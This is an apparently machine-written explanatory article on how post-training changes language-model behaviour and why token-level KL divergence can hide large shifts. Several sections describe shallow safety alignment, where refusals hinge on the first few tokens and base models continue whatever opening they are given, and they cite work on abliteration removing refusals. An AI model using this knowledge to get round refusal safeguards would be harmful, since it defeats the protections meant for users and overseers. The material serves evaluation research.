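# Measuring how post-training changes the concepts in a language model's text, and what token-level divergence misses

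## Post-training and token-level divergence

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or word fragment, in a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model that can continue a document. Post-training is all later training, which teaches the model to answer questions, decline certain requests and keep to a recognisable manner. Researchers usually report how far post-training has moved a model as a divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after. This measures only the size of the change, so two models with the same divergence from the same starting model can differ in how much violence their stories contain, or in whether they comply with requests that the starting model refused.

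### From logits to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given a context, which is the prompt plus the response so far, the model computes a real number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. A program then picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

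Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", and the prompt asks how to pick a lock. If the model computes logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Sampling draws a token at random with those probabilities, so six in ten responses open with "Sure". The logits are divided by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 sharpens them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so every response here would open with "Sure". Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature goes to zero.

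The same logits therefore produce different text under different decoding settings, and researchers often use more than one setting in a single project. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten completions per prompt at temperature 0.7 to find out which facts a model had already mastered, then tested the fine-tuned versions with greedy decoding.

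### The stages of post-training

Most post-training recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, as it did with documents in pretraining. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this stage mainly teaches the model the question-and-answer format and prepares it to follow instructions.

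In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to many such judgements and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) used DPO to train GPT-2, a small and old model, to write favourable film reviews. They sampled four responses to each prompt, formed all six pairs and used a sentiment classifier to choose the winner of each pair.

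Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check of whether the response is correct. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known solution. This training accounts for most recent gains in mathematical and coding ability, and it is often the last stage of post-training.

Lambert illustrates the combined effect with two models' continuations of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a plant-breeding convention and some calendar facts, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Lambert also notes that supervised fine-tuning updates the model one token at a time, whereas RLHF scores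 the response as a whole, a difference that matters for measurement.

Reinforcement learning has a known weakness: the reward is only a proxy for what developers want, and a model under strong pressure will find responses that score well and read badly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the typical outcome as low-quality or unnatural language that the reward model nonetheless rates highly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, commonly a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

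average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where KL is the divergence defined below and the coefficient β sets how dear each unit of distance is. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give three reasons for the penalty: it limits drift in the language, over-optimisation of the reward, and the forgetting of earlier skills. The practice has also made divergence a kind of currency. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes, researchers commonly compare training algorithms at a fixed KL distance from the initial model and prefer the one that earns more reward for the same distance.

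### Behaviour, and the model one compares it with

Because a language model samples its text, a single response reveals little about its behaviour. For measurement, a model's behaviour on a chosen set of prompts is its distribution over responses to each prompt, where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it produces response *y* to prompt *x*. That probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the response, including that of the token that ends it. A change in behaviour is a change in these distributions, and it depends on the prompts as much as on the model. For example, post-training may transform a model's replies to insults but leave the recipes it writes unchanged.

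It depends equally on the reference model. Comparing an assistant with its base model captures everything that post-training did, including the trivial change from continuing the page to answering. Comparing it with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning isolates the last stage. The second comparison is the relevant one for testing whether a new round of training has weakened refusals, since a base model has no settled habit of refusing.

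Published work does not always make the choice of reference model clear. Shah and colleagues write that they use "the initial base model" as the reference throughout, yet two of their three starting points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had already been post-trained by their developers. "Base" here means the model from which the run started. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, state the reference row by row. They compare Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they compare several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the instruct model.

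### KL divergence, in both directions

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*v*) · ln [ P(*v*) / Q(*v*) ]

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. For each token one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, weights it by the probability under P and adds up. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat; with the logarithm to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

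Return to the request about the lock. The reference model Q gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After a round of training that favours refusal, the changed model P gives them 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.09 ln(0.09/0.60) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = −0.171 + 0.989 − 0.023 = 0.795 nats.

With the roles exchanged, the sum is

KL(Q ‖ P) = 1.138 − 0.330 + 0.230 = 1.04 nats.

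The two directions disagree because each weights the tokens by a different model's probabilities. Work on post-training calls KL(P ‖ Q) the reverse KL, where P is the changed model and Q is the reference model, and KL(Q ‖ P) the forward KL. Reinforcement learning normally uses the reverse KL as its penalty. It grows steeply when the changed model puts probability on tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model, but it is barely affected when the changed model drops a token. If the changed model gave "Well" zero probability, "Sure" 0.10 and "Sorry" 0.90, the reverse KL would be 0.81 nats, almost the same as before, while the forward KL would be infinite.

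This tolerance for omission may reduce variety. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that earlier studies found responses became less diverse while reward rose, and that researchers blamed the KL term. They developed versions of DPO that use other divergences, including forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two models alike. One forms the average distribution M = (P + Q)/2, measures the KL divergence from each model to M and takes the mean of the two results:

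JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In the example, M is (0.345, 0.60, 0.055) and the result is 0.205 nats. Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. These properties make it convenient for comparing models that differ a great deal, but they also mean that its values are not on the same scale as KL values.

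Two further properties of KL divergence mislead readers of published figures. First, it depends on the temperature. If both models in the example run at 0.5 instead of 1, the reverse KL rises from 0.80 to 1.56 nats, even though the weights are unchanged. Second, the divergence from base model to final assistant may be larger or smaller than the sum of the divergences of the separate stages, so readers cannot calculate the total from a developer's stage-by-stage reports.

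### From one token to a whole response

The formula applies just as well to whole responses, with *y* in place of *v* and the sum running over every possible string. Nobody can carry out that sum, since the strings are infinite in number. The chain rule makes the quantity manageable. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging the log-ratio at one position over the tokens that the changed model might write there gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that context. Averaging over contexts as well gives

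KL(P ‖ Q) = E [ Σ KL( P(· | *x*, *y*₍<t₎) ‖ Q(· | *x*, *y*₍<t₎) ) ]

where the sum runs over positions *t*, *y*₍<t₎ is the response up to that position, and the expectation E is over responses that the changed model P writes itself. Amini and colleagues state the rule as a theorem and credit its proof to earlier work by Malagutti and others. In words: sequence-level divergence is the expected sum of token-level divergences along the changed model's own samples.

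The divergence over a whole response depends on how often the changed model produces each context. Suppose every response in the example is two tokens long, and the second-token divergence is 0.05 nats after "Sorry", 2.0 nats after "Sure" and zero after "Well". The changed model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 9% of the time, so the second position contributes 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 2.0 = 0.225 nats. Adding the first position's 0.795 nats gives 1.02 nats for the whole response. The large divergence after "Sure" adds only 0.18 nats because the changed model rarely opens that way. If the contexts were weighted by how often the reference model produces them, the second position would contribute 1.2 nats.

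Papers and training logs report several different quantities under the name "the KL". For this one pair of models they come out as follows.

| Quantity reported as "the KL" | Value in the example (nats) |
|---|---|
| First token of the response only | 0.80 |
| Mean over positions of a fixed text, here one that opens with "Sure" | 1.40 |
| Mean over positions of the changed model's own samples | 0.51 |
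| Sum over a whole response, averaged over the changed model's own samples | 1.02 |

A fixed text that opened with "Sorry" would have given 0.42 in the second row.

Ye and colleagues used a modified first-token version. They took the ten highest logits of the fine-tuned model, looked up the logits of the same ten tokens in the pre-trained model, and applied the softmax to each set of ten before computing the KL. They did this because pre-trained models give high probability to filler words such as "the" and "a", which would otherwise dominate the comparison. For Llama-3-8B, the KL between the fine-tuned and pre-trained models fell as the fine-tuning set grew from 60 to 240 examples and rose again with larger sets, while accuracy on facts the model had known well declined. The measure is informative about answers to factual questions, but it excludes by design any changes fine-tuning made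 to filler words, and it cannot detect differences after the first token.

With a fixed text, both models are given identical contexts, so the measurement takes little compute and is easy to repeat. However, as the table shows, the text may include contexts that the changed model would almost never produce. Averaging over the model's own samples avoids this problem and reflects what users encounter, but each model then has its own set of contexts.

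Divergence summed over a whole response grows with the response's length. Kini and colleagues apply the chain rule to reasoning models and split the divergence into one part from the reasoning trace and another from the final answer given the trace. Even if the answers stay close to the reference, modest differences per token can add up to a large total over a long trace. The total also depends strongly on the prompts. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they report a whole-response KL of 8.47 on questions that test whether a model abstains when it lacks up-to-date knowledge, 19.28 on everyday moral judgements and 345.65 on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. Because the results for the same two models span a forty-fold range, a figure for the divergence between them is meaningful only if the prompts are named.

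Estimates of the divergence also have sampling error. The simplest method draws a response from the changed model and takes its log-ratio. In the example, a draw of "Sorry" contributes +1.10 and a draw of "Sure" −1.90, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative. Amini and colleagues reduce this error by sampling only the contexts and computing the divergence exactly over the full vocabulary at each position. On their film-review model, the average KL was 6.76 nats, and with one sample per prompt the new method cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. An estimator common in RLHF software, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, did much worse when they applied it to whole responses, returning 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its formula contains the ratio of the reference model's probability to the changed model's,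 which becomes very large on the rare samples that training had made improbable.

The choice of estimator also affects what a KL penalty does during training. Shah and colleagues show that adding the plain log-ratio to the training loss does not, on average, pull the model towards the reference, because the term's expected gradient is zero. Adding Schulman's estimator to the loss, as the popular algorithm GRPO does, pulls the model towards the reference, but its gradient is not the one that would minimise the sequence-level divergence. Of the four configurations they examined, only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave an unbiased gradient. In their experiments on mathematics problems, that configuration and GRPO's trained stably, while the other two led to instability or collapse. A developer's statement that it used a KL penalty is therefore no evidence of how close the model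 stayed to its reference, and the distance has to be measured after training.

### A sense of scale

A divergence of 0.4 is hard to interpret without other values to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide such values in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They ran a large collection of public models on the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a standard training corpus, and recorded the log-probability each model assigned to each text. From these they estimated the divergence between pairs of models in bits per byte of text, a unit that allows comparison between models with different vocabularies.

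Across 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the median distance was 0.40 bits per byte, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of the same type, such as two descendants of Llama 3, and 2.2 for random pairs drawn from all types. Training runs of one small model that differed only in the random seed ended up 0.12 apart. The authors roughly estimate that the texts contain 0.71 bits of information per byte, so the median distance between a base model and its fine-tuned version is more than half of that.

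The mean for fine-tuning was 1.5 and the standard deviation 3.6, so the median doesn't reflect the few models that moved very far. Each model's parent was identified from metadata on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and in more than a dozen pairs the "base" model was itself instruction-tuned, as with Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figure of 0.40 therefore describes fine-tuning as practised on Hugging Face, rather than the full change from base model to assistant.

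In their results, storing a model's weights in 8 bits, a routine way to save memory, produced a median divergence of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did, though in a different set of models. The estimator may partly explain this odd-looking result. It takes half the variance, across texts, of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and does not compare next-token distributions. If a model becomes slightly worse at code and slightly better at prose, this variance rises quickly, because small differences per token add up over a text and the variance squares the total. The texts average 972 bytes, perhaps 240 tokens, so 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats per text. If the average change per token varied between texts with a standard deviation of only 0.1 nats, that alone would produce about 290 nats. The figures are therefore useful for ranking changes against one another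 on this corpus, but a poor guide to the per-token divergence that a training log would show.

These distances are also measured on documents that neither model wrote. Kishino and colleagues found that new samples from the Pile gave nearly identical distances between the checkpoints of one small model, with a correlation of 0.99. They did not examine other kinds of text, such as replies to users' requests, where post-training has most of its effect.

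## Why a small divergence can go with a large change in behaviour

A single published divergence figure can miss a large change in behaviour because it is usually an average over tokens and prompts. A concept such as compliance may depend on a few tokens of a response, or come up on only a few prompts. If the original and post-trained models make the same predictions everywhere else, the average stays close to zero even when the behaviour has changed completely. Whether behaviour depends on so little text is an empirical question, and the answer differs between kinds of training.

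However, a divergence measured over whole responses caps how far any concept can shift, so a small enough value rules out a large shift.

### What a small divergence rules out

A judge scores a response by reading it, so two models that write the same texts with the same probabilities must receive the same scores. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, extends this to models that differ. For any prompt,

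KL(scores under P ‖ scores under Q) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

where P and Q on the right are the two models' distributions over whole responses. The theorem holds because scoring lumps responses together. Take a judge that decides only whether a response refuses, and let A be the set of all refusals. Then

Σ P(*y*) ln [ P(*y*) / Q(*y*) ] ≥ P(A) ln [ P(A) / Q(A) ]

where the sum runs over the responses *y* in A, and P(A) and Q(A) are the models' total probabilities of refusing. The two sides are equal if training multiplied the probability of every refusal by the same factor. If it also changed which refusals are most likely, the left side is larger, and the judge ignores the excess. Adding the same inequality for all other responses gives the theorem. A noisy judge makes no difference, provided that its errors depend on the text alone and not on which model wrote it.

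In the picked-lock example, the first token diverged by 0.795 nats. A judge who records only whether the response opens with "Sorry", whose probability rose from 0.30 to 0.90, finds a divergence of 0.794 nats, nearly all of the total. Recording only whether it opens with "Well", which fell from 0.10 to 0.01, gives 0.071 nats. The same change in a model can therefore be large for one concept and small for another, but the divergence for either concept cannot exceed the total.

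Pinsker's inequality turns the cap into percentage points. If a concept is present in a share *q* of the reference model's responses and a share *p* of the changed model's, then

|*p* − *q*| ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

In the lock example, the right side of the bound is 0.63 and the share of replies opening with "Sorry" rose by 0.60, so the actual change can be close to the bound. The bound also limits the change in the average of a graded score from 0 to 1. For a set of prompts, the bound uses the average divergence under the square root and limits only the average change across the set. If 5% of the prompts account for all the divergence, their average divergence is twenty times that of the whole set.

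These guarantees hold only if the divergence is measured over whole responses generated by the model named first in the formula, with the same decoding settings as the texts given to the judge. Divergence averaged over a fixed document gives no guarantee about generated text.

Even the right kind of divergence figure is rarely small enough to rule out a large change in behaviour. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token looks negligible, but over a 200-token response it comes to 2 nats, and Pinsker's bound on the change in a behaviour's frequency is then 100 percentage points. The data processing inequality gives a slightly tighter bound, but a behaviour could still rise from 2% of responses to 67%. Guaranteeing a change of less than 5 points requires a divergence below 0.005 nats for the whole response, or 0.000025 per token. A 5-point rise is somewhat easier to rule out for rare behaviours,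 since going from 1% to 6% takes at least 0.059 nats. But the smallest whole-response divergence that Kini and colleagues report for any of their models is 8.47 nats, about 1,700 times the limit for the 5-point guarantee.

### A few decisive tokens

Suppose that a reference model opens its reply to dangerous requests with a refusal 98% of the time, and that after further training it does so 2% of the time. Suppose also that training changed nothing else, so that both models continue any given opening in the same way. The first token then diverges by

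0.02 ln(0.02/0.98) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.74 nats

and the later tokens by nothing. Averaged over a 300-token response, that is 0.012 nats per token. If dangerous requests make up 5% of the test prompts and the models agree on the other 95%, the average falls to 0.0006. Yet if the opening settles whether the model complies, compliance with dangerous requests has risen by 96 points.

None of this conflicts with Pinsker's inequality, which allows a behaviour change of any size when the whole-response divergence is 3.74 nats. Dividing it by 300 tokens makes the divergence look harmless. Sampling error adds to the problem, because the divergence over the mixed prompts averages 0.19 nats per response, barely more than the standard deviation of 0.16 that Amini and colleagues found for the simple estimator on their film-review model.

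The example assumes that a refusal depends on its opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, giving two assistants the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then gave the corresponding base models refusal openings to continue. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the base Llama model's ordinary responses harmful, compared with 2.1% to 16.4% when the response began with a refusal, depending on the wording. For the base Gemma model, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so post-training can produce most of the visible change in behaviour by making the opening likely.

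Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each assistant and its base model at each token position, on a fixed set of harmful answers written by another model. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Their explanation is that the reward in reinforcement learning depends on responses the model itself produces, so once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training does little to change what would follow a different opening.

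Later work shows that how far into a response the change extends depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. In total, a training schedule called Staged-Competence suppressed these tokens about three times as much as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. After such training, the divergence would be spread over far more of the response, so averaging would hide less of it.

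### Sparse shifts under reinforcement learning

Refusals suit the argument well because they are short and formulaic. For other behaviour, one has to count the positions at which the two models differ. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), an early attempt, runs the untuned base model at every position of a response from Llama-2-chat and sorts the response's tokens into three groups by their rank among the base model's candidates. But rank is a crude measure. With two candidates, a token that goes from a probability of 0.55 to 0.95 stays in first place although the distributions diverge by 0.41 nats, while a token that goes from 0.45 to 0.55 moves into first place with a divergence of only 0.02 nats.

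*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one using the algorithm DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO. They sampled 32 responses from each trained version to every problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and ran the base model over the same text.

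The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO uses no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why so few of its positions diverged. On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied widely, with isolated peaks throughout. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model produced divergence at many more positions and higher divergence across the whole response, so the sparsity is specific to this kind of reinforcement learning.

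To find out how much these few positions matter, the team generated solutions using tokens from both models. In one experiment, the base model generated the solution, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two distributions diverged by more than a threshold. The reverse experiment swapped the two models' roles. The counts below include only draws that changed the token.

| Model that writes | Model that supplies tokens | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
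|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

The number of changed tokens was even smaller for SimpleRL on AIME 2025. Changing thirteen tokens per response raised the base model's score from 5.3% to over 14%, above the trained model's 12.7%.

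Only a few changes were needed to recover the accuracy. Recovery alone is not surprising, because if the program drew from the trained model wherever the two models differed at all, the mixture would be the trained model. Most of the tokens were also unremarkable. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The tokens that the base model supplied in the reverse experiment mostly looked reasonable to a human reader.

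The changed tokens were few only in relative terms, though. Accuracy rose and fell gradually with the number of changes, so no single token mattered as much as the opening does in a refusal. The percentages imply that the base model's responses with SimpleRL's help were about a thousand tokens long. If 38 positions in such a response diverged by 0.3 nats each and the rest did not diverge, the average would be 0.011 nats per token and the total 11 nats. So here too a small average can go with a large total, and it is the total that limits how much behaviour can change. These results also concern accuracy in mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil a solution. The amount of violence in a story probably depends less on single words.

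### Fewer branches

If a few early choices settle how a response continues, a post-trained model should have few likely continuations, and a base model that starts with the right words should behave much like it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) examined both predictions in *LLM Probability Concentration*. Their measure, the branching factor, is *e* raised to the average entropy per token, where the entropy of a next-token distribution is −Σ P(*v*) ln P(*v*). A model with a branching factor of 12 is as unpredictable as one that chooses among 12 equally likely tokens at every step.

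Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and short stories, using 50 samples to estimate each value. Post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall and by up to ten at the start of a response, for example from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on. They attribute much of that decline to the model conditioning on its own earlier text, which also happens without post-training.

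In their nudging experiments, they gave a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant, and its branching factor dropped quickly. They conjecture that post-training mainly steers a model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model already had. The results with supplied refusals also suggest this. But the branching factor measures variety, not content. A nudged base model may become as predictable as an assistant and still write different things, so these experiments support the argument less directly than the judged responses of Qi and colleagues do.

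### Near-ties under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding can also turn a small divergence into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the reference model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.55 and "Sorry" with probability 0.45, and training swaps these probabilities. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.02 nats. With sampling, the share of refusals rises by 10 percentage points, almost exactly the maximum under Pinsker's inequality. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the share rises from 0% to 100%.

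The inequality still holds, but greedy decoding changes the distributions it applies to. A temperature of 0.1 turns the probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 into 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence between the two models becomes 1.53 nats. The divergence grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. An evaluator who measures divergence at temperature 1 and behaviour under greedy decoding is measuring two different pairs of distributions, so the measured divergence does not limit how much the behaviour can change.

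The effect on a whole test set depends on how many prompts are close to a tie. In the example, training shifts the difference between two logits by 0.4. If that difference is spread evenly between −4 and 4 across the prompts, the shift reverses the greedy answer on only 5% of them. The overall rate changes a lot only when many prompts are close to a tie, as in a test set of borderline requests. Individual answers can flip much more easily, and a reader who compares two models on a few greedy responses may mistake such flips for a broad change in character.

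Reinforcement learning seems to act on positions where the base model was uncertain, though not only there. In *Sparse but Critical*, SimpleRL's divergence was concentrated at such positions, while DAPO also overrode confident predictions.

### Prompts that never elicit the behaviour

A divergence describes only the prompts it was measured on, so a test set of recipes can give a value of zero for two models that respond differently to every request for a weapon. Similarly, developers compute the KL penalty in reinforcement learning on the training prompts, so a run on mathematics problems restrains the model's replies to those problems and affects other replies only indirectly. Kini and colleagues note that a limit on average KL may not prevent harmful changes on rare or adversarial inputs. It is also not always obvious which prompts to include. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026)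 found that models edited to stop refusing also predicted rising share prices 7 to 12 points more often, on a task that neither the original nor the edited models had refused.

One remedy is to measure divergence on the prompts that matter. Kini and colleagues did this for toxicity, ethical judgement and questions about recent news. They also scored the responses, so we can check whether divergence tracked behaviour. The table gives their results for three reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, each compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under neutral system prompts. The toxicity score is the average from Perspective API, an automatic classifier, on a scale of 0 to 100. The ethics prompts ask whether an everyday action is "wrong" or "not wrong".

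| Model and training | KL on toxicity prompts (nats) | Change in toxicity score | KL on ethics prompts (nats) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 346 | +11.7 | 19.3 | +46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, distillation from a stronger model | 357 | +11.4 | 26.6 | +49.8 |
| s1.1, supervised fine-tuning | 474 | +28.4 | 410 | +100 |

Within each group of prompts, the model with by far the largest divergence also changed the most, and the two with similar divergences changed by similar amounts. Kini and colleagues conclude that the largest KL values tend to accompany the sharpest regressions. The table supports this conclusion, but only with one outlier and two almost indistinguishable models.

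Across groups of prompts, a larger divergence does not always go with a larger change in behaviour. DeepScaleR diverged by 346 nats on the toxicity prompts, where toxicity rose by 12 points, and by 19 nats on the ethics prompts, where refusals rose by 46 points. Length explains part of the difference, since the toxicity prompts ask for a continuation of about 150 words and the ethics prompts for one or two words. Toxicity and refusals are also measured in different units, but the mismatch occurs even when the unit is the same. When the system prompt encouraged toxic language instead of being neutral, the divergence of s1.1 stayed at 474 nats, while its increase in toxicity over the instruct model fell from 28 points to 16.

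The refusal column may also overstate how often s1.1 declined to answer. s1.1 was counted as refusing every ethics question when the prompt had no worked examples, but none when it had five. Five examples would be unlikely to eliminate real refusals completely, so s1.1 more likely failed to give its verdict in the required form without them. The divergence of 410 nats may then reflect a change of format more than a change in willingness to answer.

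Divergence also doesn't show whether a behaviour increased or decreased. Distillation raised toxicity by 11 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 17 points at 7 billion and by 5 points at 14 billion. The paper gives no KL for the larger models, but even if it did, those values would show only how much each model had changed.

### Large divergence, same behaviour

The data processing inequality limits how far any concept can shift when the divergence is small, but a large divergence can occur without any concept shift. Suppose that a reference model opens its answers with "Sure" 95% of the time and "Certainly" 5% of the time, and that training reverses the proportions. The divergence at the first token is 2.65 nats, over two thirds of the figure for the vanished refusals, yet judges of violence, sexual content or compliance would score the answers the same. Slight changes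 in preference between synonyms also increase the divergence without shifting these concepts. At 0.05 nats per token, they add up to 15 nats over 300 tokens.

A loss of variety alone can also produce a large divergence. If a base model has 12 equally likely openings and post-training reduces the branching factor to 1.2 by favouring one of them, the divergence at that position is ln(12/1.2), or 2.3 nats, even if all 12 openings mean the same. With a branching factor two to five times lower over the whole response, an assistant can easily show a large divergence per token from its base model. A small divergence therefore goes with a large change in behaviour mostly between neighbouring stages of training, such as before and after a round of reinforcement learning.

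### Divergence by prompt, position and span

A defender of divergence as a measure can reasonably blame most of these examples on the averaging and the choice of prompts, both of which are easy to change. In the refusal example, the divergence on dangerous requests is 3.74 nats at the first token, which would be easy to see in a table with a row for each class of prompt and a column for each position. Developers could publish such tables, list the positions with the highest divergence, or search automatically for the prompts that produce the most divergence.

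Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, report divergence by span of text. They used reinforcement learning to make Google's assistant Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, picked out the factual claims in the answers and marked each as supported or unsupported. The researchers then averaged the per-token KL between the original and trained models separately for supported and unsupported claims. They wanted the models to differ on unsupported claims and agree on supported ones. On text from either model, the divergence was 10–20% larger on unsupported claims, with large variation between training runs that differed only in random seed.

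Prasad and colleagues take this as some evidence that training acted mainly where it should. But the difference is modest and has another possible explanation. The same change in logits produces more divergence where a model is uncertain. A logit shift of 0.4 between two candidates adds 0.02 nats of divergence if they are almost tied, but only 0.001 if one of them starts with a probability of 99%. Models are plausibly less certain when they state something false, so even training that had nothing to do with facts might produce a larger divergence on unsupported claims. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with a second model, trained for an unrelated purpose.

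Breaking the divergence down by span also requires someone to label the text, and the labels are informative on their own. In the same experiment, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original, while the number of claims per answer hardly changed (63.4 against 63.6). These figures are easier to interpret than a ratio of divergences. Unlike a count of false claims, though, the divergence by span shows where in the text the models differ.

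Breaking the divergence down by prompt and position can therefore reveal a large change behind a small overall number, as long as the breakdown includes the prompts and positions where the change occurs. It does not identify the change. A divergence of 3.74 nats on the first token could equally come from refusals falling from 98% to 2%, refusals rising from 2% to 98%, or a switch in which of two greetings is more common. Someone has to read the responses, or score them for the concept in question, to tell which change occurred.

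## What counts as violence, sexual content or compliance in a text

Scoring responses for violence requires a rule for what counts as violent. A news report of a murder, a threat and instructions for building a bomb could all qualify, and published rules differ on each. Post-training can make one kind of text more common and another rarer, so the measured amount of violence may rise under one reasonable rule and fall under another.

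### Concept axes

A concept axis is a function *s*(*x*, *y*) that scores a response *y* to a request *x*. On a yes-or-no axis, the score is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, so a model's average score is the share of its responses that contain the concept. A graded axis also allows values in between. The concept shift between two models is the change in the distribution of scores when both answer the same requests. A judge only estimates the score, and researchers can partly correct for its errors, but they can't correct for a definition that leaves out what the reader cares about.

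Violence and sexual content are properties of the response, so the score reduces to *s*(*y*). A stabbing in a story is violent whatever the user asked for. A judge may still need the request to understand the response, since "about four minutes" could refer to boiling eggs or strangling someone. Annotators for *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, therefore evaluate the response and use the prompt only for context and for signs of the user's intentions.

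Compliance depends on the request as well as the response, so nobody can score it from the response alone. *XSTest* (2023), a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, gives the example "instead of smashing a piñata, you could decorate it". Under the test's rubric, this is a full refusal if the user wants to smash a piñata, because it only offers an alternative. The same sentence would comply fully if the user had asked what else one can do with a piñata.

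Combining labels for harmful requests and harmful responses does not measure compliance either. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) labels conversations separately for intent, an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for content, harmful material that appears in the conversation. A request for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the model declines, while a user who asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread may receive harmful content without having intended any harm. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, both labels are negative whether the model provides it or refuses.

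### Presence, intensity, endorsement and instruction

Violence in a text may not be graphic, and even a graphic description may not express approval. A text can also mention a poisoning without explaining how to carry one out. Moderation classifiers, which companies use to filter harmful text, differ in which of these distinctions they make.

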